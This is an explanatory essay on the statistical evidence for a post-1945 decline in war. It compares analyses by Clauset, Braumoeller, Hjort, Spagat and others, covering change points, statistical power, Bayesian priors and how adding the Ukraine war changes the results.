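So few wars have killed 10 million people that the years between them are weak evidence about whether war changed after 1945. Somewhat smaller wars are more common, so researchers can learn more by comparing those that began before and after the supposed change. Several groups did this between 2018 and 2020, using mostly the same wars. Some found a decline and others did not, partly because they asked different questions.

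### Clauset's simulated histories

Clauset counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which puts it in the top quarter of the COW list. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 through 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Ten of them began from 1914 through 1939, or one every 2.7 years. Only five began from 1940 through 2003, or one every 12.8 years: the Korean War, the Vietnam War, the Iran–Iraq War, the Gulf War and the border war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. The Second World War counts in the earlier period because it began in 1939.

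To test whether chance could produce this pattern, he simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the years in which the 95 wars began but gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. The same size could be drawn more than once, so a simulated history might contain two wars as deadly as the Second World War, or none. A war's date had no effect on its size, so a simulated war after 1945 was as likely to be large as one before.

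About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars, and 11 percent contained a period as violent as 1914–1939, with ten or more large wars within 27 years. Clauset concluded that chance can easily explain the long peace, and that even the era of the World Wars was not especially improbable.

The simulation keeps the real starting years, so it tests only whether wars became smaller and cannot detect a fall in their number. In the COW list, however, new interstate wars became slightly more frequent, with 56 beginning in the 117 years from 1823 through 1939 and 39 in the 64 years from 1940 through 2003.

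The starting years also help explain the 62 percent. The COW list has only 24 new wars from 1830 through 1893. If each has about a one in four chance of being large, the chance of five or fewer large wars in that period is about 41 percent. Five were in fact large, and COW lists no other large wars that began from 1829 through 1903. So the record already contained a 75-year period with as few large wars as 1940–2003, and the most violent decades in the record came soon afterward. This is a good precedent for Clauset's view, but it is flawed because COW leaves out so many nineteenth-century wars.

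Clauset then estimated how long the postwar pattern would have to last to stand out from the simulations. He extended the simulations beyond 2003, with new wars beginning at their historical rate, and compared them with a record in which large wars kept occurring once every 12.8 years. That record had to continue for about 100 more years before 95 percent of the simulated histories had more large wars than it did. If no large wars occurred after 2003, the pattern would reach this threshold only a few decades sooner.

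He writes that the results "cannot rule out" a change in the process that generates wars, but that any change cannot have been dramatic. He also suggests that the stability of the global record may be a coincidence. Peace among the European powers may have been offset by more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, a test that treats the whole world as one system could miss a large change in relations among the great powers.

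### One set of counts, three answers

Clauset's counts of large wars can give very different p-values. The simplest calculation treats the early rate as known. Nineteen large wars in the 117 years from 1823 through 1939 make 0.162 per year, so 64 years at that rate should bring about 10.4. If large wars arrive by a Poisson process, the chance of five or fewer is

*e*^(−10.4) × (1 + 10.4 + 10.4²/2 + 10.4³/6 + 10.4⁴/24 + 10.4⁵/120) ≈ 0.05

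But nobody knows the early rate exactly, because a process that averages fifteen or twenty-four wars could also have produced nineteen. The second calculation avoids this problem by using the total of 24 large wars in 181 years. If the rate never changed, each of these wars had a 64 in 181 chance of falling in the later period, whatever the rate was. The chance of five or fewer falling in that period is then about 10 percent.

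Clauset's own figure answers a third question, which is whether a quiet stretch would turn up anywhere in the record.

| Question | Chance if nothing changed |
|---|---|
| Five or fewer large wars in 1940–2003, with the early rate known exactly | 5% |
| Five or fewer in 1940–2003, with the early rate uncertain | 10% |
| Five or fewer in any stretch of at least 64 years | 62% |

The difference between the last figure and the others comes almost entirely from letting the quiet stretch fall anywhere. In Clauset's simulation, the 39 wars that began in 1940–2003 each have about a 25 percent chance of being large. The chance that five or fewer are large is about 5 percent, so his model would make the postwar period look unusual if he had tested only those years.

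The right question depends on why people chose 1945. If they chose it because the following decades were quiet, they could have chosen any other quiet stretch, and Clauset's question is the fair one. But there were reasons to expect a change in 1945 that had nothing to do with later wars, such as nuclear weapons and the founding of the United Nations. Someone who predicted at the time that these would prevent large wars could fairly use the 5 or 10 percent figure.

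Most people were somewhere in between. Gaddis named the long peace only after forty years of it, but he would hardly have proposed a new era beginning in, say, 1887. Someone equally ready to announce a long peace after 1918 or 1991 had three chances to find one. Multiplying the p-value by three is a cautious correction, and it turns 10 percent into almost 30 percent. The evidence from these counts is therefore weaker than the first two rows of the table suggest, but much stronger than the last row suggests.

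The choice of the earlier period matters just as much. Nine large wars began from 1823 through 1913, or about one every ten years. At that rate, 64 years would bring an average of 6.3 large wars, with a 39 percent chance of five or fewer. The postwar decades look peaceful mainly by comparison with 1914–1939. From these counts, it is hard to tell whether the period after 1945 was unusually peaceful or the one before it was unusually violent.

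### Sizes before and after

In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, Braumoeller tested the question more directly by comparing the distributions of war sizes before and after the Second World War, rather than counting large wars. He could not distinguish the two distributions. He concluded that the apparent decline of war is, in the Mershon Center's words, "a statistical anomaly".

A comparison like this doesn't require a definition of a large war, but it can easily miss a change that affects only some sizes, as a simple analysis of the COW data shows. In a University of Oslo blog post, Nils Lid Hjort put the median war before 1945 at 11,808 battle deaths and the median war after it at 5,330. Although the median fell by more than half, war sizes vary so much that he did not consider the difference between the two distributions drastically significant. In slides from a later University of Oslo talk,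 Hjort tested the median and the upper quartile (the size that a quarter of wars exceed) separately. Only the change in the upper quartile was significant (p = 0.022).

Clauset's counts show the same thing. Nineteen of the 56 wars that began by 1939 were large (34 percent), compared with 5 of the 39 that began later (13 percent). If the share had not changed, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 large wars would fall in the later period is about 1.7 percent. This is the strongest evidence in the COW list for a decline, but it applies to the share of wars that become large. The number of large wars per year fell by less, because wars began more often after 1939.

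### Looking for the date of the change

A change-point analysis tries every possible date instead of assuming that any change came in 1945. For each date, it fits one distribution to the earlier wars and another to the later ones, then selects the date at which the two distributions together make the observed wars most probable.

Hjort and Céline Cunen, then a doctoral student, first tried this in January 2018, days before Clauset was to lecture at a seminar in Oslo. They used the 51 wars above 7,061 battle deaths, the range in which sizes roughly follow a power law. The best date for a change was February 7, 1965, when the Viet Cong attacked Camp Holloway, an American base in Vietnam. According to the University of Oslo post, the tail exponent was about 0.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 0.93 for the 14 later ones. If both values were right, the chance that a war above the threshold would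 reach the size of the Second World War fell from 3 percent to 0.07 percent.

Pinker praised the analysis on Twitter, although a break in 1965 does not fit well with any explanation that begins with Hiroshima. Cunen was more cautious, saying in *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* (Røsjø, 2018) that the result was not "bomb-proof" because the margin of error was somewhat too large.

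Hjort reported a p-value of 0.007 for the difference between the two groups, but this overstates the evidence. The F test he mentions gives about 0.017 when recalculated from the published means. More seriously, an ordinary p-value assumes that the researcher chose the date in advance, but Hjort used the date that made the difference look largest. Someone who tests ten unrelated dates has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant at the 5 percent level, even if nothing changed. Neighboring dates in a war record are related, so the problem is smaller than the number of dates suggests, but it is still serious. Hjort also ran a test that does not depend on picking a date, which gave a p-value of 0.06. A version of that test with no special sensitivity to a single break did not reject constancy at all.

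The result also depends heavily on the Vietnam War, which killed about a million soldiers by COW's count. The best break comes just after that war begins, so Vietnam is the last war of the deadlier era. Moving the break one war earlier puts Vietnam in the later era and raises the recalculated p-value from 0.017 to about 0.08.

In the published article, Nygård and colleagues fitted a distribution to all 95 wars instead of only the largest, and the most likely date of the change moved to 1950. Nygård says in Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars after the Korean War have killed a quarter as many people as those before it. Cunen's doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales* (2018), describes an earlier version of the analysis, in which the date was very uncertain but the fall in the upper quartile was significant.

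In the thesis, Cunen acknowledges that the method assumes exactly one abrupt change, which excludes gradual declines, cycles and multiple breaks, and that it gives a best date even for a series in which nothing changed. Cunen adds that the team should perhaps have tested whether the record was constant before looking for a break in it. The team seems to have done so later, since Hjort's slides (2023) summarize the published article as showing that the record is "not quite stationary", with various tests giving p-values of about 0.04.

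The estimated break moves from 1965 to 1950 when the researchers model all 95 wars instead of only the largest. Using all the wars nearly doubles the data, which makes a change easier to detect. But most of the added wars are small, so the model may show a break because ordinary wars became less deadly, even if the chance of an enormous one stayed the same. Modeling only the largest wars avoids this problem but leaves just 14 wars after 1965 to estimate how the tail has changed. The 1950 result is therefore better evidence that the sizes of wars changed, while the 1965 result is more relevant to the risk of an enormous war but much less reliable.

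### More than one change

*Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) allows any number of breaks, so it can describe a violent era with calmer periods on both sides, which an analysis limited to one break cannot. It also does not assume that war sizes follow a particular formula. The algorithm divides the wars into consecutive segments and measures how well a single distribution describes each one. Adding segments always improves the fit, so the algorithm penalizes each break and chooses the division with the best total score.

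The number of breaks found depends on the penalty, so Fagan and colleagues first tried many methods on artificial data. Most did badly, and some found more than fifty breaks in a series that had only one. The two best rules for setting the penalty, mBIC and CROPS, also made many mistakes. In series of 600 wars with no change, mBIC correctly found no break only about 55 percent of the time, and CROPS found three or more false breaks about 64 percent of the time. Fagan and colleagues therefore trust a break mainly when both rules find it. Requiring agreement should prevent many false alarms, but both rules use the same war data and algorithm, so they may sometimes make the same mistake.

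They applied the method to COW's interstate, civil, colonial and non-state wars together, and found breaks in 1913 and 1946. Dividing deaths by world population produced further possible breaks in 1883 and 1994, but the two rules agreed less often. The results were less clear for Gleditsch's list of interstate and civil wars. The rules did not agree on any break in the absolute number of deaths, though the candidates again included dates just before the First World War and just after the Second. Deaths per head showed a clear break in 1994. Across all their analyses, they see the strongest signs of change around 1910 and 1950, and possible changes in the 1830s and 1990s.

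Fagan and colleagues write that this supports the long peace, "albeit via an argument for the 'great violence'". Likewise, in the simple counts, the postwar decades look unusual compared with 1914–1939 but not with the century before.

The breaks could also reflect a change in the kinds of wars on the list. Colonial wars nearly disappeared after the European empires dissolved, while civil wars became more common. If these kinds of war typically differ in size, the combined distribution will change even when each kind stays as deadly as before. The breaks in 1913 and 1946 are therefore good evidence that the mixture of wars changed, but weaker evidence that any given war became less likely to grow.

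### Changes that appear only per head

Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel chose 1945 and 1950 as candidate dates instead of searching for one, then tested whether wars of various sizes made up a smaller share of all wars afterward. They found evidence for a decline from 1950, but only when they measured wars in battle deaths per 100,000 of world population.

In *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), van Weezel tried to estimate the probability of a decline, which a p-value does not provide. He used 570 interstate and civil wars from Gleditsch's list and treated every year from 1859 to 1970 as a possible break. For each year, he estimated the share of earlier wars that exceeded a given size, updated the estimate with the later wars, and calculated the probability that the updated share was lower. He then averaged the results over different sizes.

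For absolute deaths, this probability never rose above 0.37, so he found no convincing evidence of a decline. For deaths per head, the most likely break was 1947, and the probability that the risk was lower afterward was at least 0.66. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an outcome "likely" at that level, but the odds are only about two to one. After 1946, wars of most per-head sizes made up about half the share of all wars that the earlier record predicted.

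Van Weezel's method understates the evidence for a change because the updated estimate still includes the earlier wars. Suppose 20 of 100 early wars were large and 10 of 100 later ones were. The method would compare 20 percent with the combined figure of 15 percent and give a probability of decline of about 86 percent. Comparing the two periods directly would give about 98 percent. Van Weezel's 0.66 is therefore probably too low, although the same bias affects the 0.37 for absolute deaths.

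The larger difficulty is again population growth. The world's population nearly tripled between 1947 and 2007, so a war with the same death toll would have killed about a third as large a share of people in 2007 as in 1947. Fagan and colleagues also found in simulations that a sudden change in population can create a break in the population-adjusted series or hide a real one. They suspect that rapid population growth in the 1950s caused one of the postwar breaks they detected.

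*Is War Less Deadly?* describes an alternative, which is to divide deaths by the combined populations of the countries at war. Population growth in countries that stay out of a war then has no effect on how deadly it looks. The measure treats the risk as arising only when governments choose to fight, so it is better for studying how destructive wars are than how dangerous the world is.

### Adding Ukraine

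All of these studies use records that end by 2007. The war in Ukraine is the only war between states since 2003 that has clearly passed Clauset's threshold of 26,625 battle deaths. The next largest, the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, killed roughly 7,000 soldiers. Adding Ukraine brings the count to six large wars in the 87 years from 1940 through 2026, or one every 14.5 years.

| | 1940–2003 | 1940–2026 |
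|---|---|---|
| Large interstate wars | 5 | 6 |
| Number expected at the 1823–1939 rate | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Chance of so few, with the early rate known | 5% | 1.3% |
| Chance of so few, with the early rate uncertain | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of so few at the 1823–1913 rate | 39% | 25% |

Surprisingly, the update strengthens the case that large wars have become rarer. At the 1823–1939 rate, there would have been almost four large wars in the 23 years since 2003, but there was only one. Even when the test allows for uncertainty in the early rate, the p-value is now below the usual 5 percent threshold.

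A small change in how wars are counted could reverse this result. The Poisson calculation assumes that wars begin independently, but several of the large wars of 1914–1939 were closely connected. The Russo-Polish, Greco-Turkish and Franco-Turkish wars grew out of the First World War. Japan's invasion of China in 1937, its border war with the Soviet Union in 1939 and the Soviet invasion of Finland can be seen as parts of the Second. Merging these six with the World Wars leaves 13 large wars before 1940, and the chance of six or fewer since then rises from 4 percent to 23 percent.

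Recent wars are also hard to classify. Cunen explains in Røsjø that Syria's war counts as an internal conflict in which other states intervened. The same is true of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, where Eritrea's army fought on the government's side. Counting both as interstate wars would raise the chance from 4 percent to 12 percent, but that would be unfair to the postwar period unless similar wars from before 1940 were also reclassified.

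A stricter test counts only the wars that began after Gaddis named the long peace in 1986, since he could not have chosen his description to fit them. Three large wars began from 1987 through 2026: the Gulf War, the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and the war in Ukraine. At the early rate, about 6.5 would have been expected, and the chance of three or fewer is 15 percent once the uncertainty in that rate is included. The count is lower than expected, as a believer in the long peace would have predicted, but forty years is too short a period to settle the matter.

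The war in Ukraine has the opposite effect on the evidence about war sizes. It has killed at least half a million soldiers, making it the seventh-deadliest war between states since 1823 by either the CSIS estimates or the higher Russian figure from Mediazona and Meduza. Four of those seven wars began after 1945: Korea, Vietnam, Iran–Iraq and Ukraine. There have been few large wars since 1945, but several have been very large. None has come close to either World War.

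Adding this one war to Hjort's analysis of the tail raises the recalculated p-value for a break in 1965 from 0.017 to between 0.05 and 0.06, even before correcting for the date being chosen after seeing the data. It also lowers the tail exponent for the later wars from 0.93 to about 0.76. With the lower exponent, the chance that a war above the threshold reaches the size of the Second World War roughly quadruples, from 0.07 percent to nearly 0.3 percent.

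## What a failure to find a change does and does not show

Clauset, Braumoeller, and Cirillo and Taleb all found no good evidence of a change in the record of war. How much this tells us depends on whether their methods would have detected a real change, and for the largest wars they probably would not have.

### Statistical power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size when the change is real. If a high-power test finds no change, a change that large probably did not occur, but a low-power test will usually find none whether or not it did. Power rises with the size of the change and the number of events, so tests on rare events have low power.

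Whether a test detects a change also depends on what it compares. Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, imagines a coin that lands heads on 250 of its first 500 flips, then becomes biased and lands heads on 35 of the next 50. The total of 285 heads in 550 flips is well within the range of chance for a fair coin (p is about 0.4), but testing only the last 50 flips gives a p-value of about 0.007. Spagat is criticizing Cirillo and Taleb, who fitted one model to two thousand years of conflict without comparing the decades after 1945 with those before.

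Clauset examines the postwar decades separately, but they contain few large wars (those with at least 26,625 battle deaths). Before 1940, a large war began every 6.2 years on average, so the 64 years from 1940 through 2003 should have brought about 10.4 at that rate. A one-sided test at the 2.5 percent level would reject an unchanged rate only if there were four or fewer, and there were five. If the rate had halved, the expected number would be 5.2 and the chance of four or fewer would be 41 percent, so the test would miss a halving more often than it detected one.

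The table shows the same test applied to other kinds of wars, with the earlier rate assumed to be known. In practice that rate is uncertain, which lowers the test's power further.

| Wars | Earlier rate per year | Years observed | Chance of detecting a 30% fall | Chance of detecting a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars in Project Mars | 1.34 | 61 | 83% | over 99% |
| Mars, above the median size | 0.65 | 61 | 49% | 95% |
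| Mars, above 100,000 deaths | 0.066 | 61 | 6% | 13% |
| COW, at least 26,625 deaths | 0.162 | 64 | 15% | 41% |
| COW, the size of the Second World War | 0.006 | 81 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are exact. If Clauset's rate of one such war in 161 years still held, the chance of none in 81 years would be 60 percent. Zero is the lowest possible count, so no result could have shown a statistically significant decline, even if such wars had become impossible in 1945.

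Researchers often aim for a power of 80 percent, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. They would need about 150 years of data after a halving in the rate of large wars to have that chance of detecting it.

Tests for a change in war sizes have a similar weakness. In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) fitted power laws to COW's interstate wars before and after the end of the Second World War, and got density exponents of 1.54 and 1.55. But only about 17 of the later wars exceed Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths, so the 95 percent interval for the later tail exponent (the density exponent minus one) runs from about 0.32 to 0.84. The chance that a war above the threshold reaches the size of the Second World War would be 8 percent if the exponent were 0.32 and 0.15 percent if it were 0.84. A real change in the exponent from 0.5 to 0.7 would make that chance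 nearly five times smaller, yet a standard test on these wars would detect the change only about one time in five.

Braumoeller also failed to reject equal slopes for the two periods. In a review of his book, Spagat objects that Braumoeller then assumes that the periods differ in no other way and declares the distributions identical. Elsewhere, Spagat quotes Braumoeller as writing that there is "no evidence" that the mechanism by which wars escalate has changed. Even if that were true, his test was unlikely to produce such evidence unless the change was very large.

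### Conventional wars since 1950

Smaller wars are common enough for a powerful test, especially in Project Mars, which includes many wars that COW's interstate list leaves out. From 1800 through 1950, 203 conventional wars began, or 1.34 a year. Spagat and colleagues calculated that, at that rate, 82 wars would be expected to begin in 1951–2011. Only 49 did, and the p-value is below 0.0001. Allowing for uncertainty in the earlier rate raises the p-value only to about 0.0005.

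The result is weaker for wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths. The earlier rate predicts about 40 of these, and there were 28, which gives a p-value somewhat above 0.03. Spagat and colleagues call this good evidence of a slowdown. But including uncertainty in the earlier rate raises the p-value to about 0.06, so it might be better to call the evidence suggestive.

For the largest quarter of wars, they find no good evidence of a slowdown. They attribute this to low statistical power, and their own analysis supports that explanation. Even near the median size, their test would detect a true 30 percent slowdown less than half the time, and it would detect one less often still as the wars get larger and rarer.

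But low power explains only why a real slowdown might fail to reach significance. The estimates themselves still contain information, and the slowdown in the Mars data shrinks as wars get larger:

| Size of war (low estimate of deaths) | Expected in 1951–2011 at the earlier rate | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the median | 42 | 21 | 50% |
| Above the median | 40 | 28 | 29% |
| Above 100,000 | 4.04 | 4 | 1% |

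Spagat says that there are always fewer actual wars than predicted. Above 100,000 deaths, this is true by 0.04 of a war.

Spagat and colleagues also ran their test on wars below each size instead of above it. They could reject an unchanged rate once the upper limit exceeded 2,700 deaths. They see this as a sign that small samples, not the type of war, explain why their tests on large wars found no change. But this test would give the same result if only small wars had become rarer, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

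Measuring deaths relative to world population makes the slowdown statistically significant for much larger wars. With the low estimates of deaths, an unchanged rate can be rejected at the 2.5 percent level for every minimum war size up to 2.7 deaths per 100,000 people, or about 213,000 deaths in a world of 7.9 billion. This is strong evidence that wars killing a given share of humanity have become rarer, though population growth accounts for part of the decline.

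The absolute result for large wars could also weaken as new wars begin. Spagat and colleagues estimate that the p-value for the largest quarter of wars would stay above 0.05 if four new wars of that size began between 2012 and 2031. There were five in the previous twenty years. Ukraine is certainly one of the new ones, and Tigray is probably another.

### Evidence that falls short of significance

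A significance threshold turns evidence that builds up gradually into a yes or no. Spagat and van Weezel illustrate this with Gleditsch's list, in which two of the 362 wars through 1945, or about 0.6 percent, were at least as large as the First World War. If that share had not changed, the chance that none of the next 212 wars would be that large is about 28 percent. After another 212 wars with none that large, the chance of the whole run would be about 8 percent. The strength of the evidence does not jump when this figure falls below 5 percent. If a very long peace would be strong evidence against an unchanged risk, a peace half as long is some evidence against it.

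A likelihood ratio measures this directly by dividing the probability of what happened under one hypothesis by its probability under another. The chance of exactly five large interstate wars in 64 years is 17.5 percent if their rate halved after 1939 and 3.1 percent if it stayed the same, so the five that occurred favor a halving by about 5.6 to 1. For wars the size of the Second World War, the chance of none in 81 years is 78 percent at half the earlier rate and 60 percent at the full rate, so their absence favors a halving by only 1.3 to 1.

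Someone who began with even odds of a halving would now put the chance at 85 percent for large wars, but only 56 percent for wars the size of the Second World War.

Knowing only that a test found no change can mislead a reader about which way the evidence points. The test on COW's large wars fails to reject an unchanged rate 98 percent of the time if nothing changed, and 59 percent of the time if the rate halved. Hearing only that it failed to reject would therefore make a reader slightly more confident that nothing had changed, even though the count itself, five large wars when the old rate predicted ten, should make the reader more confident that the rate had changed.

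The likelihood ratio does not escape the problems with the earlier rate, however:

| Wars counted | Expected if nothing changed | Actual | Odds in favor of a halved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large interstate wars, 1940–2003, compared with 1823–1939 | 10.4 | 5 | 5.6 to 1 |
| The same, through 2026 | 14.1 | 6 | 18 to 1 |
| Through 2026, with linked wars merged into the two World Wars | 9.7 | 6 | 2 to 1 |
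| Through 2026, compared with 1823–1913 | 8.6 | 6 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Mars wars above 100,000 deaths, 1951–2011 | 4.0 | 4 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Wars the size of the Second World War, 1946–2026 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 to 1 |

Most of the strength of the 18 to 1 odds comes from treating every large war of 1914–1939 as a separate event. The Mars wars above 100,000 deaths favor an unchanged rate by about 2 to 1. That is weak evidence, but Spagat and colleagues slightly overstate this when they say they found no positive evidence for an unchanged rate among the largest wars.

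Likelihood ratios also support part of Clauset's conclusion that if the process behind interstate wars changed, "it cannot have been a dramatic shift". If the rate of large wars had fallen by 90 percent, we would expect only about one in the 64 years. Five occurred, which is nearly nine times as likely under an unchanged rate as after such a fall, so he is right to rule out a change of that size for large wars. But the absence of wars the size of the Second World War since 1945 is about 1.6 times as likely after a 90 percent fall as under an unchanged rate. Counting such wars therefore sets no useful limit on how far the risk of another has fallen.

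### The probability of a decline

Spagat and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely a decline is. They start with a prior, which is a range of beliefs held before seeing the new data. Their prior for the rate of conventional wars after 1950 is centered on an earlier rate, and they update it with the 49 wars that followed to get a posterior.

With a prior based on 1800–1950, the earlier rate is higher than 99 percent of the posterior. That comparison treats the earlier rate as known exactly. In a second comparison, between random draws from the posterior and random draws from the prior, the later rate is lower 91 percent of the time. With a prior based only on 1900–1950, when wars began less often than in the nineteenth century, the first comparison gives 94 percent and the second gives 79 percent.

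The 91 and 79 percent figures probably understate the evidence for a decline because, as with van Weezel's estimates, the posterior includes the information from before 1950, which pulls it toward the earlier rate. Estimating the rates before and after 1950 separately, with no prior preference for any rate, gives a probability of over 99.9 percent that conventional wars have become less frequent than in 1800–1950, and about 90 percent that they have become less frequent than in 1900–1950.

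As Spagat and colleagues exclude more of the smaller wars, the probability of a decline falls toward 50 percent. When they count only wars with more than about 30,000 deaths, some versions of the calculation put it slightly below 50 percent. The effect of the choice of prior also begins to reverse. Wars overall were most frequent in the nineteenth century, so including that century in the prior makes the later decline look larger. But several of the very largest wars came in 1900–1950, so for large wars a prior based on those years makes the decline look larger.

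For the largest wars, there is so little new data that the posterior stays close to the prior. A probability near 50 percent for these wars therefore mostly reflects the prior and is not evidence that the risk is stable.

### Who has to prove what

Clauset calls Richardson's constant-risk model "the appropriate null hypothesis" for patterns in interstate war. There is a good case for starting with it, because it is simple and makes definite predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Starting with it also guards against the temptation to explain every lucky run. In Nautilus' *Here’s Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, Clauset says he will only believe what can be "convincingly proved using hard-nosed statistics and data".

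Yet in the same interview, he says that democracy, alliances, trade and international organizations apparently reduce the risk of war, and that their effects may just be slow to appear in the statistics. He also says that a model which included who fought whom, where and why might detect a change sooner than his own, which would need another 100 to 140 years.

He also does not think the process that produces wars has always been the same. If it stays as it has been since 1823, his median estimate of the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years. He takes the fact that no such war happened earlier in history as evidence that the process changed at some point before the last two centuries. It certainly changed in one respect, since the world did not have a billion people until around 1800. The assumption of an unchanging process therefore covers only a particular period, and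 anyone who makes it has to explain why that period should extend past 1945.

Spagat's main objection is that accepting a hypothesis because a test did not reject it is a well-known fallacy. The same tests would probably not reject a steady decline in war either. Spagat and van Weezel give a sharper example, in which wars with more than 5 million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945 while everything else stayed the same. No war since then has come close to 5 million, so the record fits this hypothesis at least as well as it fits an unchanged risk, even though the two imply completely different futures.

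Spagat also argues that it makes no sense to consider only the dates and sizes of wars. If a losing team starts to win just after it hires an admired coach and several good players, nobody would forecast its next season from past results alone. The analogy is fair, but it assumes people can recognize a good coach before the team starts winning. If they admire the coach only because the team is winning, they are counting the same evidence twice.

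*Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) presents a statistical method that lets researchers name dates when a change seems likely, and makes it harder to place a break far from them. Jacobs and Chen named 1914 and 1939, applied the method to all four of COW's lists of wars, and found breaks in 1913 and 1946. Fagan and colleagues, who deliberately named no dates, had found changes at around 1910 and 1950, so naming dates probably did not create these two breaks. But it did remove several others that a standard method had found. People know 1914 and 1939 as turning points partly because of the deaths in the data, so the result is not independent evidence that those dates are special. The invention of nuclear weapons is a better reason to expect a change, since it does not come from the death counts.

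The starting assumption matters more for the largest wars. Suppose one person starts with even odds that the rate halved, and another starts with odds of four to one against. After seeing five large wars in 64 years, the first puts the chance of a halving at 85 percent and the second at just under 60 percent, so both now think it more likely than not. For wars the size of the Second World War, the first moves only from 50 to 56 percent and the second from 20 to 24 percent, so their remaining disagreement comes almost entirely from what they believed beforehand.

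So neither side's view of enormous wars should be accepted by default. A government deciding whether to keep its precautions against nuclear war has good reason to assume that the risk has not fallen, because wrongly relaxing them could do far more harm than keeping them unnecessarily. But this reason for caution is not evidence about the risk itself. A historian who wants to know what probably happened after 1945 has no such reason to favor the view that the risk stayed the same.

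### From ordinary wars to enormous ones

Enormous wars are too rare to test for a change, so the obvious alternative is to learn about them from ordinary ones. According to *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, Richardson's power law implies that there is no fundamental statistical difference between catastrophic wars and more common, less severe ones. If wars of every size also have the same underlying causes, a fall in the number of ordinary wars should mean a similar fall in the number of enormous ones.

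In the Mars data, the rate of new wars fell by 40 percent after 1950. If the rate of wars the size of the Second World War fell equally, one would occur about every 270 years on average instead of every 161. The chance of at least one in the next century would drop from about 46 percent to 31 percent. That would be an important change, but counting such wars could not confirm it for centuries.

Even if one curve fits the sizes of all past wars, whatever prevents small wars may not prevent large ones. The sizes of forest fires also roughly follow a power law. Firefighters can put out nearly all the small fires without making the largest any rarer, and may even make the largest worse by letting dry wood build up.

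Clauset himself suspects that different processes may produce wars above and below 7,061 deaths. Civil wars are about three times as numerous as interstate wars, but he leaves them out because they have different causes and fewer of them become very large. Spagat and van Weezel include them because they see no theoretical reason to separate the two. Adding civil wars gives a test more power, but we learn more about great-power war only if both kinds of war respond to the same causes. Van Weezel's own analysis makes a still broader assumption, which he says is open to debate, that one process generates wars all over the world.

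*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) combines battle deaths with the frequency of words such as "anti-war", as Pinker suggested. The extra data can date a change more precisely. But the method assumes that the words and the deaths changed at the same time, which the paper calls a "strong assumption". If they changed at different times, the combined estimate could give a precise but wrong date.

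The Mars data fit an equal fall in the frequency of wars of every size, but they also fit a fall limited to smaller wars. Wars above the median size made up 48 percent of the total before 1951 and 57 percent afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3). If all wars had become 40 percent rarer, we would expect about 2.4 wars with more than 100,000 deaths after 1950. There were four, and the chance of at least that many would be about 22 percent. A test for a shared cause has the same low power as a test for a change in the largest wars.

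Most of the evidence for a decline is about how often wars begin, but the frequency of enormous wars also depends on how likely wars are to keep growing. If wars now begin less often but are more likely to grow, enormous wars could be as frequent as before.

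## What causes large wars, and whether the causes have changed

Enormous wars are too rare for counting them to reveal much, but researchers can also study how wars begin and grow. The Second World War is the only war of its size since 1823, while hundreds of recorded cases show an ongoing war becoming more or less deadly from one year to the next. These cases can teach us about enormous wars if the largest wars grow in the same way as the others. Similarly, someone who knows why the great powers stopped fighting each other can check whether that reason still holds, without waiting another century for a statistically significant result.

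### How a small war becomes an enormous one

A war can become large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time or escalates. Clauset and the political scientists Barbara Walter, Lars-Erik Cederman and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch tried to separate these possibilities in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. They used yearly estimates of battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 for 299 civil conflicts and 22 interstate ones. The data include conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, far fewer than COW requires.

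For each pair of consecutive years, they divided the deaths in the later year by the deaths in the earlier one. They call the result an escalation factor, λ. If *x*₁ soldiers die in the first year, the total is

*X* = *x*₁ (1 + λ₁ + λ₁λ₂ + λ₁λ₂λ₃ + …)

with one term for each year of the war. In 44 percent of cases the factor was exactly 1, partly because the dataset often spreads a total for several years evenly across them. The other factors follow a power law in both directions, with a density exponent of about 2.1, or a tail exponent of 1.1. Fighting is therefore about as likely to grow tenfold as to shrink to a tenth. The team puts the chance that deaths roughly double in the next year at 10 percent, and the chance that they grow tenfold or more at 1 percent.

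Equal chances of growing and shrinking do not cancel out. If a war that kills 10,000 people this year is equally likely to kill 100,000 or 1,000 next year, the average is 50,500. A few large factors in a row can turn a small war into a huge one, as in this invented example:

| Year | Escalation factor | Deaths that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
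| 3 | 10 | 100,000 | 112,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 300,000 | 412,000 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 150,000 | 562,000 |

Five years of fighting at the initial level would have killed only 10,000. With the same factors in reverse order, the total would be 186,000, because the intense fighting would start later and last for less time.

This war is 150 times as deadly in its fourth year as in its first. If each year's growth factor is independent and follows the fitted distribution, about one in 150 wars that last at least four years would grow that much even without an unusual cause.

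### Why wars between states can keep growing

Civil wars that kill more than about 500 people a year tend to become less deadly the next year, but the interstate conflicts in the data show no such tendency. The team suggests that the sides in a civil war have only one country's population to draw on and that rebels often struggle to recruit more fighters, whereas governments can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies. Foreign support may loosen these limits. The war in Afghanistan killed almost a million people in battle between 1979 and 1992, and for much of that time the United States was arming the rebels and Soviet troops were fighting for the government.

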